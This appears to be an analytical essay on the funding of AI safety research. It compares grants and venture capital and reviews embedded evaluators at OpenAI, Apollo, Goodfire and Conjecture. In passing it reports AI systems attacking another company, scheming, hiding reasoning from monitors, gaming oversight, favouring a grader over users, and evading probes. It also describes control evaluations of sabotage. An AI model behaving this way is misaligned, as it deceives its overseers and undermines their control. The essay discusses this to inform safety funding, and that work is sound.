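On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced its first agreements with embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside the company with access to some of its internal models and records. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, Goodfire, METR and the nonprofit research lab Transluce. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked another company, because those problems arose much earlier in development.

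METR, Transluce, Apollo and Goodfire have different financial ties to OpenAI. METR takes no money from AI companies. Transluce isn't taking payment for its six-week pilot, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment and workspace, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo's usual policy is to charge. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that its role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI explored acquiring Goodfire and was turned down. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, has invested in Goodfire.

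The others refuse payment but still work under restrictions. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. It can also ask for redactions. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about such models. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that its report on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team.

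Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. Apollo can publish what it learns in these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, says only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

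The agreements include some protection. OpenAI can't demand redactions from Apollo simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Readers will at least know that something is missing, though not how important it is.

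Relying on a developer for access to its models may limit an evaluator's independence as much as being paid by the developer does. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which reviews earlier research, notes that developers decide who can examine their models, and that researchers who probe them risk losing access or facing legal threats. An evaluator that upsets a developer could lose the access it needs to do its work, even if the developer doesn't pay it. A paid evaluator could also lose income, and if it is venture-funded, it would have to explain the loss to its investors.

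One remedy is to take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. It ranks self-review lowest. Most outside audits of algorithms rank higher, but the audited company still pays for them. The highest grade goes to an auditor that someone else appoints and pays, and that has enforceable rights of access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that regulators make companies fund evaluations without letting them choose the evaluator.

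*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) accepts for-profit auditors but recommends that they disclose financial ties, observe a waiting period when staff move to or from a company they audit, and limit the other services they sell to that company. An evaluator that followed these rules might have to choose between auditing a developer and selling it monitoring software. That would probably make the evaluator more trustworthy but less profitable, which is a reason to fund it with a grant.

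Even a financially independent evaluator can share a developer's blind spots if it uses the same AI model. *Who Audits Whom* considers a fault that the developer misses with probability p_A and an AI auditor with probability p_B, where ρ is the correlation between the two misses. The chance that both miss it is

p_A p_B + ρ√(p_A(1 − p_A)p_B(1 − p_B))

If an AI agent and the software monitoring it each miss 10% of faults, both will miss the same fault 1% of the time if their misses are independent, and 5.5% of the time if the correlation is 0.5. A donor considering a monitoring company should ask whether its software runs on the same model as the agents it watches, since that could make their misses more correlated.

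### Work without a natural buyer

Researchers in alignment theory study, for example, whether a training method would still work on an AI more capable than the people supervising it. A company could keep a good answer secret and charge for it, but that would destroy much of the answer's value, because it would do the most good if every developer used it, including those that wouldn't pay.

Most published basic research also has few paying customers. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) lists 21 areas of technical safety research that it wanted to fund. One of its favourites was control evaluations, in which one team plays an AI trying to sabotage its developer without getting caught, and another team tries to stop it. In another, researchers deliberately train a model to misbehave on certain inputs, then test whether safety methods can find or remove the fault. A business might pay to run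 such tests on its own agents, but it has little reason to pay for inventing them and publishing the method.

Open Philanthropy also excluded simple mistakes, such as made-up facts, from its work on misbehaviour, because it expected developers to fix them as their models improved. Many customers would pay to avoid those mistakes today.

Research on AI welfare studies whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. If they do, the systems that would benefit have no money to pay for the research. Developers could fund it, but they have a reason not to, because an unwelcome finding might force them to change a profitable product. Public advocacy also has trouble finding paying customers, because a good safety law protects people whether or not they paid for the campaign, while the companies it would affect can easily afford lobbyists.

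A watchdog could sell reports on AI companies to investors or insurers, but it would reach far more people by publishing them. It can't take the companies' own money, and even donations from their employees can be a problem. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, subject to limits, but METR now refuses them from employees of the leading companies. That rules out the money that Anthropic's staff are preparing to give away, so a donor without ties to these companies may add more by supporting METR than by supporting a group that can accept that money.

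### When only part of the research sells

Some companies do research that nobody would buy directly but sell a by-product of it. Apollo's monitoring researchers develop methods that its product team turns into Watcher, and they learn from how Watcher performs for customers. Apollo publishes findings from this work, so customers help pay for research that anyone can read. But Apollo also studies whether future AI systems will scheme, that is, secretly pursue goals their developers didn't intend, and few Watcher customers would pay for that. Profits from Watcher could eventually fund this research if Apollo's directors and investors agreed.

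A donor can ask how much of the company's budget goes to research that a grantmaker would have funded. E from the earlier calculation is 0.2 if a fifth of the budget goes to such research, the research is as useful as the best grant, and the product does no good. If the product prevents serious harm, E could be much higher. The donor should also ask whether the research would continue if the product no longer needed it.

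An organisation can have a product without becoming a company. Transluce makes Docent, a tool for analysing how AI agents behave, but says in a funding appeal that it uses donations so that it can design its technology openly and in the public interest.

Other tools sell well today but may not work on more capable systems. Apollo made evaluations its second priority in 2026 because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Monitoring may have the same weakness. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports concern at Anthropic that reading a model's answers and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is already much better at this unwritten thinking than Anthropic's earlier models.

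A customer whose monitor misses a well-hidden sabotage sees no alert and may assume that nothing happened, so a tool could keep its customers even after it stopped catching the failures that matter most to the donor. Regular tests against models that researchers have trained to hide what they are doing would be a better guide than sales. A donor could ask for these tests before investing, or pay for them with a grant.

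Researchers can also favor work with near-term uses for reasons other than commercial pressure. Anthropic's interpretability team, which doesn't depend on selling its tools, used to focus on a long-term attempt to understand neural networks fully. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had shifted toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are that models have already misbehaved in serious ways, that investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that other ways of monitoring models may be getting worse.

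Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems and measuring the results. Anyone who expects very capable AI soon might make the same choice, whether they work for a startup, a large company or a nonprofit. So if the monitoring company plans only eighteen months ahead, that doesn't show its investors made it short-sighted. Anthropic's team still does some basic science, but because two leading teams are moving away from the long-term programme, a grant to continue it is less likely to duplicate work a large company would do anyway.

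### How large the market could become

Forecasts of the assurance market vary widely, but the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, Frontier Economics, and the research firms Gartner (2026) and Dell'Oro Group (as reported in ISE Magazine) all predict rapid growth.

| Source | What it measures | Starting point | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | Spending on securing AI | About $2.8bn in 2026 | $4.8bn in 2027, $7.7bn in 2028 |
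| Dell'Oro | AI systems security | Virtually zero in 2026 | Nearly $8bn by 2030 |
| Frontier Economics | British AI assurance | £1.01bn in 2024 | £6.53bn by 2035 |
| UK government | British AI assurance | £1.01bn in 2024 | Over £18.8bn by 2035 |

Gartner and Dell'Oro don't agree on whether a market exists today, so they must be counting different products. The British figures measure gross value added, which is what firms produce minus what they buy from others. Frontier Economics assumes the market keeps growing at about its recent rate, or 18% a year. The government's figure requires growth of 30% a year and depends on Britain removing barriers to using AI. The present market may also be smaller than it looks. Of the 524 British firms that supply assurance, only 84 specialise in it, and they account for about £360 million of the £1.01 billion, according to BCS, the professional body for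 computing.

Most of the forecasters benefit from high estimates. Research firms sell reports to companies that hope to enter these markets, and the British government wants assurance to become an export industry as well as a safeguard. DNV's *Shaping the future of AI assurance* states that 95% of industrial AI pilots fail because people can't trust them to scale safely. But DNV sells certification and invests in assurance startups, and pilots can also fail because they cost too much or aren't useful. Juniper, which has published its own report on the market, invests only in AI assurance and must persuade its backers that the market will grow. The forecasts may still be right, but donors should give more weight to signed contracts and renewals.

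The donor's financial return depends less on market size than these disagreements suggest. With the 8% stake from the first example, the donor would make ten times their money if someone bought the monitoring company for $125 million. At a price of five times annual revenue, the company would need annual sales of $25 million, or about 0.3% of Gartner's forecast for 2028. Even if that forecast were four times too high, the company would need only 1.3% of the market. Winning that share against nearly 60 other sellers is the harder part, and the donor can't tell from the market forecasts whether these three engineers can do it.

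## How each source of money selects research agendas

One donor's choice about the monitoring company will hardly affect the field, but many such choices together determine what safety researchers work on. When funders choose among plans that founders already have, they affect which projects start and which grow. This is a selection effect. A funded team may also alter its plan to suit its funder. That change comes from pressure rather than selection, so choosing more carefully at the start won't fully prevent it.

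### Starting, growing and changing

A founder who wants venture capital needs a large market in mind before the company exists. *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?*, by the founder of Coordinal Research, describes three years of going back and forth over this. The founder saw few areas outside cybersecurity and evaluations where a company could do important safety work and also reach a big enough market. People in this position can stay in research or start a nonprofit, build a company that makes money without addressing the important problems, or pursue a controversial idea on instinct. At the time of writing, Coordinal, which works on automating safety research, had spent two months moving towards becoming a nonprofit.

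Grantmakers can ask for projects that have no market. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is a call for founders to pursue "social good that the markets won't provide on their own". It lists initiatives that Coefficient wants started and offers a bounty for referring a successful founder. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million over five months for research areas listed by Open Philanthropy's staff and their technical advisers. Such lists can get neglected work started, but a researcher whose idea isn't listed has to persuade a grantmaker that it should be.

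A company depends on investors' opinions until it has customers, and then it can grow without anyone's approval. Manifund accepts that a startup without revenue relies on venture firms' trust instead of grantmakers' trust. &Truth raised its $70 million that way. A nonprofit depends on funders' opinions for as long as it relies on grants. Coefficient Giving recently renewed its support for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years, more than double what it gave in the previous four years. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, so two people can decide how large a research agenda becomes.

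Both kinds of money also change the teams that receive them. Customers can pull a company away from the rare failures it meant to study. A grantee may grow faster than it intended, because Coefficient encourages the teams it believes in to propose bigger budgets for computing and salaries. A bigger budget could help a lab whose experiments are too small, but could also draw a lab towards research that uses a lot of computing.

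### A model with a hundred projects

Suppose a hundred teams want money, and the good they would do follows a bell curve. The best of them will lie about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, where a standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely results spread. No funder can see impact in advance, so each picks the team that scores highest on some signal. If the signal's correlation with impact is *r*, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the chosen team's expected impact is

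2.5 × r

standard deviations above the average. Picking the most profitable team yields 0.75 if profit correlates with impact at 0.3. A grantmaker whose judgement correlates with impact at 0.5 gets 1.25.

| How the funder picks | Correlation with impact | Expected impact | Chance of a below-average project |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| By profit | 0.3 | 0.75 | 22% |
| By a grantmaker's judgement | 0.5 | 1.25 | 8% |
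| By both together | 0.55 | 1.4 | 6% |
| With perfect knowledge | 1 | 2.5 | 0% |

These correlations are invented. A grantmaker with a correlation of 0.2 would do worse than an investor who went by profit. The comparison depends on which signal tracks impact better, and having more projects to choose from makes little difference. An investor who went by profit would need to choose from about 40,000 projects, instead of 100, to match the grantmaker's 1.25.

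The row for both signals describes a donor who understands safety research and pays attention to what sells. If profit and the grantmaker's judgement are related only because each tracks impact, as this row assumes, profit adds only a little to a good grantmaker's judgement.

The table probably overstates investors' results, because they can't see profit in advance either. Suppose their forecasts correlate with eventual profit at 0.5, and are related to impact only through profit. The forecasts then correlate with impact at 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and the expected result falls from 0.75 to 0.38. Revenue is a better signal in later rounds, when investors can look at actual sales.

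The profitable project could still do more good if the company grows larger than the nonprofit. A score of 0 means an average project, which may still be useful. If the average project does 2 units of good and a standard deviation is 1 unit, the profitable project does 2.75 units and the grantmaker's choice does 3.25. The company would then need to be about 18% larger than the nonprofit to do as much good, assuming its good grows in proportion to its size.

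If the average project does no good, every below-average project is harmful, and a funder who chooses by profit has a 22% chance of picking one. A harmful company will also grow if it sells well. Impact may not follow a bell curve either, since a few projects could do far more good than the rest. If each standard deviation triples a project's impact, a project at 0.75 standard deviations does 2.3 times as much good as a typical one, a project at 1.25 does 3.9 times as much, and the best of the hundred does nearly 16 times as much. Both funders would then miss most of the good they could have funded.

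The model also assumes that the same hundred teams approach both funders and that each team does what it proposed. In practice, a founder who can't find a market may never approach an investor, and the company that scored 0.75 at the start may score much less after three years of adapting its work to customers' demands.

### Revenue as a signal

Manifund argues for revenue mainly because it brings faster and more direct feedback. A company can learn within days that customers don't want its product, while a group funded by donations may wait months for a funder's decision. That decision is also a less direct signal, because grantmakers often have to work out what future people would want, whereas customers know what they want. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* quotes a comment by Dave Orr that nonprofits easily end up doing work that sounds good to funders but changes nothing in the real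 world.

An organisation can get some of this feedback without shareholders. Manifund, for example, covers most of its costs with a 5% fee on donations made through its platform. If donors and grantees stop finding the platform useful, its income falls.

AE Studio, a consultancy that also does alignment research and wants more alignment startups, suggests that founders who can't tell whether they are making progress on alignment as a whole could choose a smaller problem and measure their progress by customers' reactions. It admits that this measure is indirect, since customers can be wrong about what works. It also hopes that investors will fund neglected ideas that existing organisations are too cautious to try, but acknowledges that its case for startups is weaker if founders crowd into the same fashionable ideas.

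The most obvious objection is that customers pay to solve their own problems. The three engineers would soon learn from their sales whether their alerts save clients time, but not whether the software could catch an agent that was hiding sabotage. Defenders of startups answer that safety work also fails when nobody uses it. Even an excellent test for dangerous behaviour does no good if no developer runs it, so finding buyers is part of the job. That is a good argument for selling tests and monitoring, but it doesn't apply to alignment theory, which developers can read for free.

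Another objection is that the most profitable teams are rarely the ones with the most impact. In the model, the most profitable team is 2.5 standard deviations above average in profit but only 0.75 in impact. Founders may widen this gap, because exceptional success at either goal usually takes an obsessive effort that nobody can give to both. A company that does a lot for safety but earns little might have done just as well if it had been a nonprofit.

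Manifund answers that revenue is only a proxy and that founders must keep checking it against their mission. It also points out that wealthy founders can pay for the next generation of safety projects, as Moskovitz has. But how founders later spend their money gives a donor no reason to think that customers selected the right research.

In *AI safety needs startups*, Mawby and Landes write that the mission drift critics worry about is often "a feature rather than a bug" when the original mission was a bad idea, and that other people at least learn something when a startup goes bankrupt. They are right that a team with a useless product should stop building it. But a team whose research is valuable and unprofitable will have the same poor sales, and its investors will press it just as hard to change direction. If it went bankrupt, that would show that customers didn't pay, which is weak evidence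 about whether the research would have made AI safer.

Manifund also argues that grantmaking can't keep up with the money. It expects funding for AI safety to grow a hundredfold and doubts that the number of trusted grantmakers can grow as much, while a market needs no central approval. But venture firms also need people to choose companies, and grantmakers can handle more money than this suggests. Manifund estimates that Coefficient has the equivalent of 75 full-time staff on AI, or about $13 million in expected 2026 grants per person. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund expects to give away $40 million with the equivalent of roughly one full-time employee. It is much harder to know whether grantmakers choose as well when each handles more money.

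### Where grantmakers go wrong

Grants have an advantage over sales as a signal of impact because grantmakers are at least trying to judge it. That advantage disappears if their judgement is poor enough, and several features of grantmaking could make it poor.

The field depends on a few people's views. By Manifund's count, Coefficient gave $409 million in 2025, nearly seven times as much as the next-largest funder. Luke Muehlhauser, then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, argued in *lukeprog's Quick takes* that most concrete progress on the worst risks comes from people working for years behind the scenes, and that public argument is a small part of what is needed. Tallinn prioritizes efforts to restrict AI, such as speed limits and off-switches. A group that campaigns for such limits might have a better chance of getting money from him, which is a good reason to want more than one funder.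 But SFF gave less than a tenth as much as Coefficient in 2025.

SFF's 2026 round also shows how hard funders can be to predict. Recommended grants in one of its three tracks totalled $31.2 million, after SFF had estimated $2–4 million. Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that organises the rounds, said the process had caused confusion and delays, and that some applications the evaluators recommended had not gone ahead. SFF later withdrew one recommendation because of the recipient's public statements. Mawby and Landes argue that venture-backed companies are less vulnerable to unpredictable funders, since a company with a strong business case can find another investor. This offers little protection to teams without a business case, which are the most likely to need grants.

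Slow grant decisions probably favour established topics, because the field changes fast and researchers who expect to wait five months have a reason to propose something that will still look sensible then. Applications for SFF's main round closed on 22 April, and SFF published its recommendations on 30 September. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that supports academic research, closed two AI safety calls in May and promised decisions in the summer, but had announced no winners by November. Grantmakers can decide much faster. Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation, and BlueDot decides on its smallest grants in five days on average.

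Failure is also hard to see. In *What I didn't expect about being a funder*, a grantmaker writes that a nonprofit with no impact can continue indefinitely if it tells donors a convincing story. When groups send him their goals, he nearly always cuts them by at least half. He finds that people have agreed with him more and laughed more at his jokes since he began giving out money, so he gets worse feedback on his own judgement. He quotes Kevin Starr of the Mulago Foundation, who says that funders never lose their jobs for failing to create enough change. A venture manager with poor returns will eventually struggle to raise another fund, though that can take many years.

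His experience comes mostly from animal welfare, where money is scarcer than in AI safety. This may explain why he would put only about 5–10% of an issue's funding into speculative projects. A funder with more money than good applications should be willing to take more risks.

Researchers may also write for their funders. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a community in which young researchers can train, find funding and publish their work without leaving the field. When the same small group of people supplies the teachers, readers and funders, a mistake they share can go uncorrected for a long time.

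Even the field's success stories can be circular, because they can treat later funding as proof that an early grant worked. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) presents Timaeus as a success because it grew from a small first grant and became part of Resolution, which has Coefficient's largest AI safety grant. This is good evidence that the early grantmakers spotted a team that a larger funder would later value, but much weaker evidence that the team's research has made AI safer.

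Wentworth (2024) argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that funders reward visible results, which leaves most researchers working on whatever is easy. He imagines two new researchers. Alice works on getting an AI to reveal what it knows when people can't check its answers. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to another field. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other so that a person can judge who is right, and he produces small but tangible results. Funders can see those results, so they keep paying him, whether or not debate addresses the problems that matter most.

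A critical review of the essay responds that much of this is sensible, because researchers should work where they can make progress. Wentworth acknowledges that the easy problems could be the right ones. But if he is right about funders, venture capital would not solve the problem, because Alice has no product and an investor would probably drop her sooner than a grantmaker would. Wentworth also suggests that the heads of AI companies adopt whichever safety theories let them keep building. A startup that sells to those companies would have customers with the same preference.

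### The evidence so far

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, from October 2024, found that 68% of the $28 million Open Philanthropy had granted for technical safety that year went to evaluations and benchmarks. The figure is rough because the analyst spent a few hours on it and classified most grants by their names. Evaluations are also one of the two areas where Coordinal's founder saw a large enough market. So the largest grantmaker put most of its technical safety money that year into a kind of work that companies could also sell, although some of the grants may have paid for tests that no developer would have bought.

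The topics a grantmaker funds don't necessarily reflect what it thinks matters. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of technical grantmakers had held back its work in this area. He also wrote that when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. The mix of topics funded in 2024 may therefore have depended heavily on who was on staff and who applied.

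Other counts are too coarse to show much about which research agendas each source funds. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) reports that 86% of SFF's $34 million went to AI and 7% to biosecurity, but it doesn't break the money down by kind of research. *Announcing Trace* introduces a database of more than 4,500 AI safety grants worth $2.8 billion, going back to 2003, which could support a better comparison. However, Manifund, which built the database, warns that AI assigned most of the topic labels and that some of the totals are guesses.

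On the venture side, Goodfire, Tilde and Wisent work on interpretability, Apollo sells monitoring, and Sequent and &Truth verify code. None of them sells alignment theory. This fits the idea that investors favour work that has customers, but six companies are too few to show how venture investors divide their money among topics.

Showing that funding changed a team's agenda is even harder, because teams without venture investors, such as the interpretability researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have also moved towards practical work. A fair test would take companies and nonprofits that began with similar plans and compare what each promised before it was funded with what it was working on two years later.

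AE Studio surveyed more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers on related questions. About 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also make AI more capable, and most thought the field was not on track to solve alignment. The first answer gives investors only weak evidence that many researchers would accept commercial work, because researchers can find some risky research acceptable without wanting to do it for a company. AE Studio also has an interest in that conclusion, since it wants more startups. The survey had no comparison group of researchers at startups. It would be more useful to ask both groups what they would study if nobody else had a say, and how much that differs from their current work.

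## What venture-funded alignment companies have done

Apollo Research, Goodfire, Conjecture and Elicit have all raised money from investors for alignment-related work. Goodfire and Conjecture started as companies. Apollo and Elicit started as nonprofits, so donors can compare what they did before and after they had shareholders. Apollo's record is the most useful because it has published its plans at intervals since 2023.

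### Apollo as a nonprofit project

Apollo Research launched in May 2023 as a project of Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit research group that acted as its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that accepts donations for a project with no charitable status of its own. In June 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,535,480 for Apollo's start-up costs. While it was with Rethink Priorities, Apollo wrote on a page for donors that it relied mainly on philanthropy.

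Apollo Research (2023) set out to study deception, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. One team would break deception down into the abilities it requires and test models for each. One ability is situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it. A second team worked on interpretability. Apollo also planned to audit the most advanced models and help governments write rules for such audits.

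When Apollo Research launched, its founders were already considering forming a company. It wrote that the choice would depend on how much philanthropic money was available and whether it could find a product that would sell and also increase safety. It suggested auditing, red-teaming and interpretability tools, but was wary of the incentives that selling them might create. It expected to leave Rethink Priorities within 6 to 12 months but stayed for more than two and a half years.

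Apollo Research built its reputation and gained access to unreleased models while funded by donors, before it had investors. According to its *About Apollo*, it tested OpenAI's o1 model before release in 2024 and published the first evidence that leading models can scheme to reach a goal given in their instructions. In 2025 it ran evaluations for all the major developers and worked with OpenAI on training meant to prevent scheming.

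### Apollo after its seed round

Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation in January 2026. It argued that demand for its research and evaluations was growing too fast for a nonprofit to serve, and that a company could more easily reach the size the problem required. It also expected AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape it. Apollo didn't explain why a nonprofit would struggle to meet the demand, but one likely reason is that donors would have to pay for engineers and salespeople long before customers paid for anything.

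Apollo raised an oversubscribed seed round, led by the venture firm 50Y, to build products. It set up a separate product team, bought intellectual property from the nonprofit, and reserved board seats for directors who are allowed to put the mission first. Donors still support its governance work and part of its research.

Apollo's product is Watcher, a monitor for coding agents. A customer's security staff set limits that no agent may cross, and its engineers configure the rest. Apollo had the idea of selling a product well before it had investors, but it chose this one much later. None of the products it suggested in 2023 was an agent monitor, probably because few businesses were using agents then.

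| | Before the seed round | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Research on scheming | Mainly tests of existing models | Mainly why scheming arises and whether future models will do it |
| Interpretability | A team of its own in 2023 | Not one of its listed areas |
| Monitoring | No product | A research group and a product group |
| Policy | Reports on internal use of AI and loss of control | The same subjects and automated AI research, with a Washington office |
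| Income | Mainly donations | Investment, sales and some donations |

Apollo probably stopped doing interpretability research before it had investors. It lists no interpretability work among its main achievements of 2024 or 2025, and Lee Sharkey, who advised the team, now works at Goodfire.

In May 2026, Apollo Research ranked evaluations below more basic questions in its research on scheming. Critics of venture funding would predict the opposite change, because developers pay for evaluations and few Watcher customers would pay for answers to the basic questions. Apollo wants to know whether future models will have aims their developers did not intend, and whether training against those aims will fail. Much of this work concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some results more than others. Apollo suspects that models trained this way on long tasks become more inclined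 to deceive people and break rules. It also studies "oversight gaming", in which a model behaves well because it has inferred that someone may be watching.

Other changes fit the critics' view better. The monitoring team is new, and Apollo's staff page lists its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, under monitoring and product, while Alexander Meinke leads research. In 2023, Hobbhahn warned about safety companies moving their best people to a product. It's normal for a founder to spend time on a new product, but Apollo hasn't published how many of its staff work on research and how many on monitoring and product. A donor would learn more from those figures than from Apollo's research plans.

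Apollo's publications since January don't suggest that it avoids offending customers. In a joint study with OpenAI, it found that as reinforcement learning went on, a model could increasingly put its grader's preferences above its user's instructions, and even above what OpenAI's leaders had said they wanted (Apollo Research). In September 2026, Hobbhahn testified to the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse (Apollo Research). Apollo sells to AI developers, so it had commercial reasons to keep quiet about both.

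The amount Apollo published before and after it became a company is harder to compare. Its blog about its organisation and methods has seven entries from the 32 months before the change and six from the nine months after. But four of those six appeared within three days, around the Senate hearing, and these counts exclude research papers.

Apollo has made at least one compromise. In September, it argued that outside evaluators need the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but MPR News reported that the pilot in November was much more restrictive. Apollo joined anyway. Its investors probably don't explain the decision, because the nonprofits METR and Transluce also joined. All three presumably thought limited access was better than none.

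The pilot should give a better indication of Apollo's independence. As Mowshowitz sets out, Apollo will examine four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the rest. If it finds a claim is false and clearly explains why, that will be good evidence that it can still criticise a developer it works with.

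### Goodfire's research and products

Goodfire has had investors almost from the start, so it has no nonprofit period to compare with. Its products have changed a lot since the first, Ember, which came out in December 2024. Ember used sparse autoencoders, networks that separate a model's internal activity into "features" that ideally each stand for one concept. For example, a customer could find the feature for sarcasm and turn it down or use it to sort messages by tone.

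Contrary Research reports that Ember cost between $0.35 and $1.90 per million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Goodfire said its early users included Apollo and the Japanese company Rakuten. It also promised to release its autoencoders as open source, and did so in January 2025, according to its list of posts. Researchers with enough skill and computing power could then do some of the same work without paying, so at this stage Goodfire was selling convenience as well as knowledge.

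By February 2026, Goodfire was working closely with a few partners on a platform for designing and monitoring models. A large part of this work is natural science. Goodfire and the company Prima Mente studied a model trained on epigenetic data (chemical changes that affect how genes behave) and found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire also works with the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research nonprofit. This research could do a lot of good, but for a donor who cares about AI safety, it counts only if the methods also help people understand dangerous models.

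On the same day as its Series B, Goodfire announced that it also wanted to control what models learn during training. Until then, it had mostly studied models after training. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, the notes to a podcast interview with two of the founders, calls this approach "intentional design" and describes it as a new pillar of Goodfire's research.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* explains the idea with text in which a model solves maths problems while talking like a pirate. Training on this text makes the model better at maths and more likely to talk like a pirate. Goodfire measures how strongly the text pushes each of the model's features, and tries to have the model learn the maths but not the pirate talk. Simply blocking the pirate feature doesn't work, because the model learns to represent the same thing another way. Goodfire says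 that other algorithms do work, at least for fairly simple behaviour.

The main experiment tried to reduce hallucinations, false statements that a model makes up. Goodfire trained a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity, to detect hallucinations and used it to reward the model for avoiding them. A model trained this way might learn to evade the probe instead of becoming more truthful, so Goodfire ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model. The model in training could then change its reward only by changing what it wrote. Hallucinations fell by half, and the probe could still detect them in the trained model.

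Many customers would pay for this, but it may reduce safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed keeping interpretability as an independent test of whether training worked. If developers also train with it, their models may pass the test and still misbehave. Goodfire acknowledges this tension and suggests training with one set of techniques and testing with another. That would help only if the two sets miss different problems. The hallucination result is encouraging, but a model that makes a factual mistake isn't trying to hide it, as a scheming model would.

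Goodfire still publishes research that anyone can use. In June 2026 it described a new way to detect when a model identifies an interaction as a possible test. In September, Ai2, a nonprofit that releases fully open models, reported that Goodfire had used those models to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and to test fixes.

Goodfire's most widely discussed publication of the year has no obvious connection to a product. It is a 26,000-word essay, published in October, in which the Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argues that neural networks are easier to understand than most researchers think. His example is a neuron in an old image-recognition model that responds to both cars and cats. The neuron seemed to make no sense until he found that it was detecting a V shape common to both. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*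 (2026) also quotes sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

Goodfire supported the same general view with measurements on language models. In one test, it removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised the work's detail but pointed out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods apply to those companies' unpublished designs.

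This research may have raised Goodfire's price. Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during OpenAI's talks with the company, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Investors may therefore have good commercial reasons to pay for basic research if it attracts staff and a rich buyer. But a buyer could stop publishing the research, so the public work that investors support may not continue after a sale.

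Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways. A $5 billion sale would have valued the company at roughly four times its Series B valuation, less than a year after that round. Investors evidently didn't force a sale for a quick profit, though they may simply have expected a higher price later.

Goodfire has become more practical since 2024, but its investors probably didn't cause this. Tom McGrath, its chief scientist, left Google to make interpretability "useful", and the Series B investors must have heard about intentional design before they invested. Smith and colleagues also describe a shift toward practical work at Google DeepMind, where no venture firm was involved. Goodfire's founders seem to have chosen investors who liked their plan.

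### Conjecture and Elicit

Conjecture tried to fund alignment research commercially before there was much of a market. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it in London in late 2021, and it raised about $10 million. The company said that being a for-profit with products on the market was the best way to reach its goals, partly because it could increase investment quickly (Conjecture, 2022). Its backers included the founders of the payments company Stripe and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. Ian Hogarth, who invested through the venture firm Plural, said he did so partly because alignment is an important unsolved problem.

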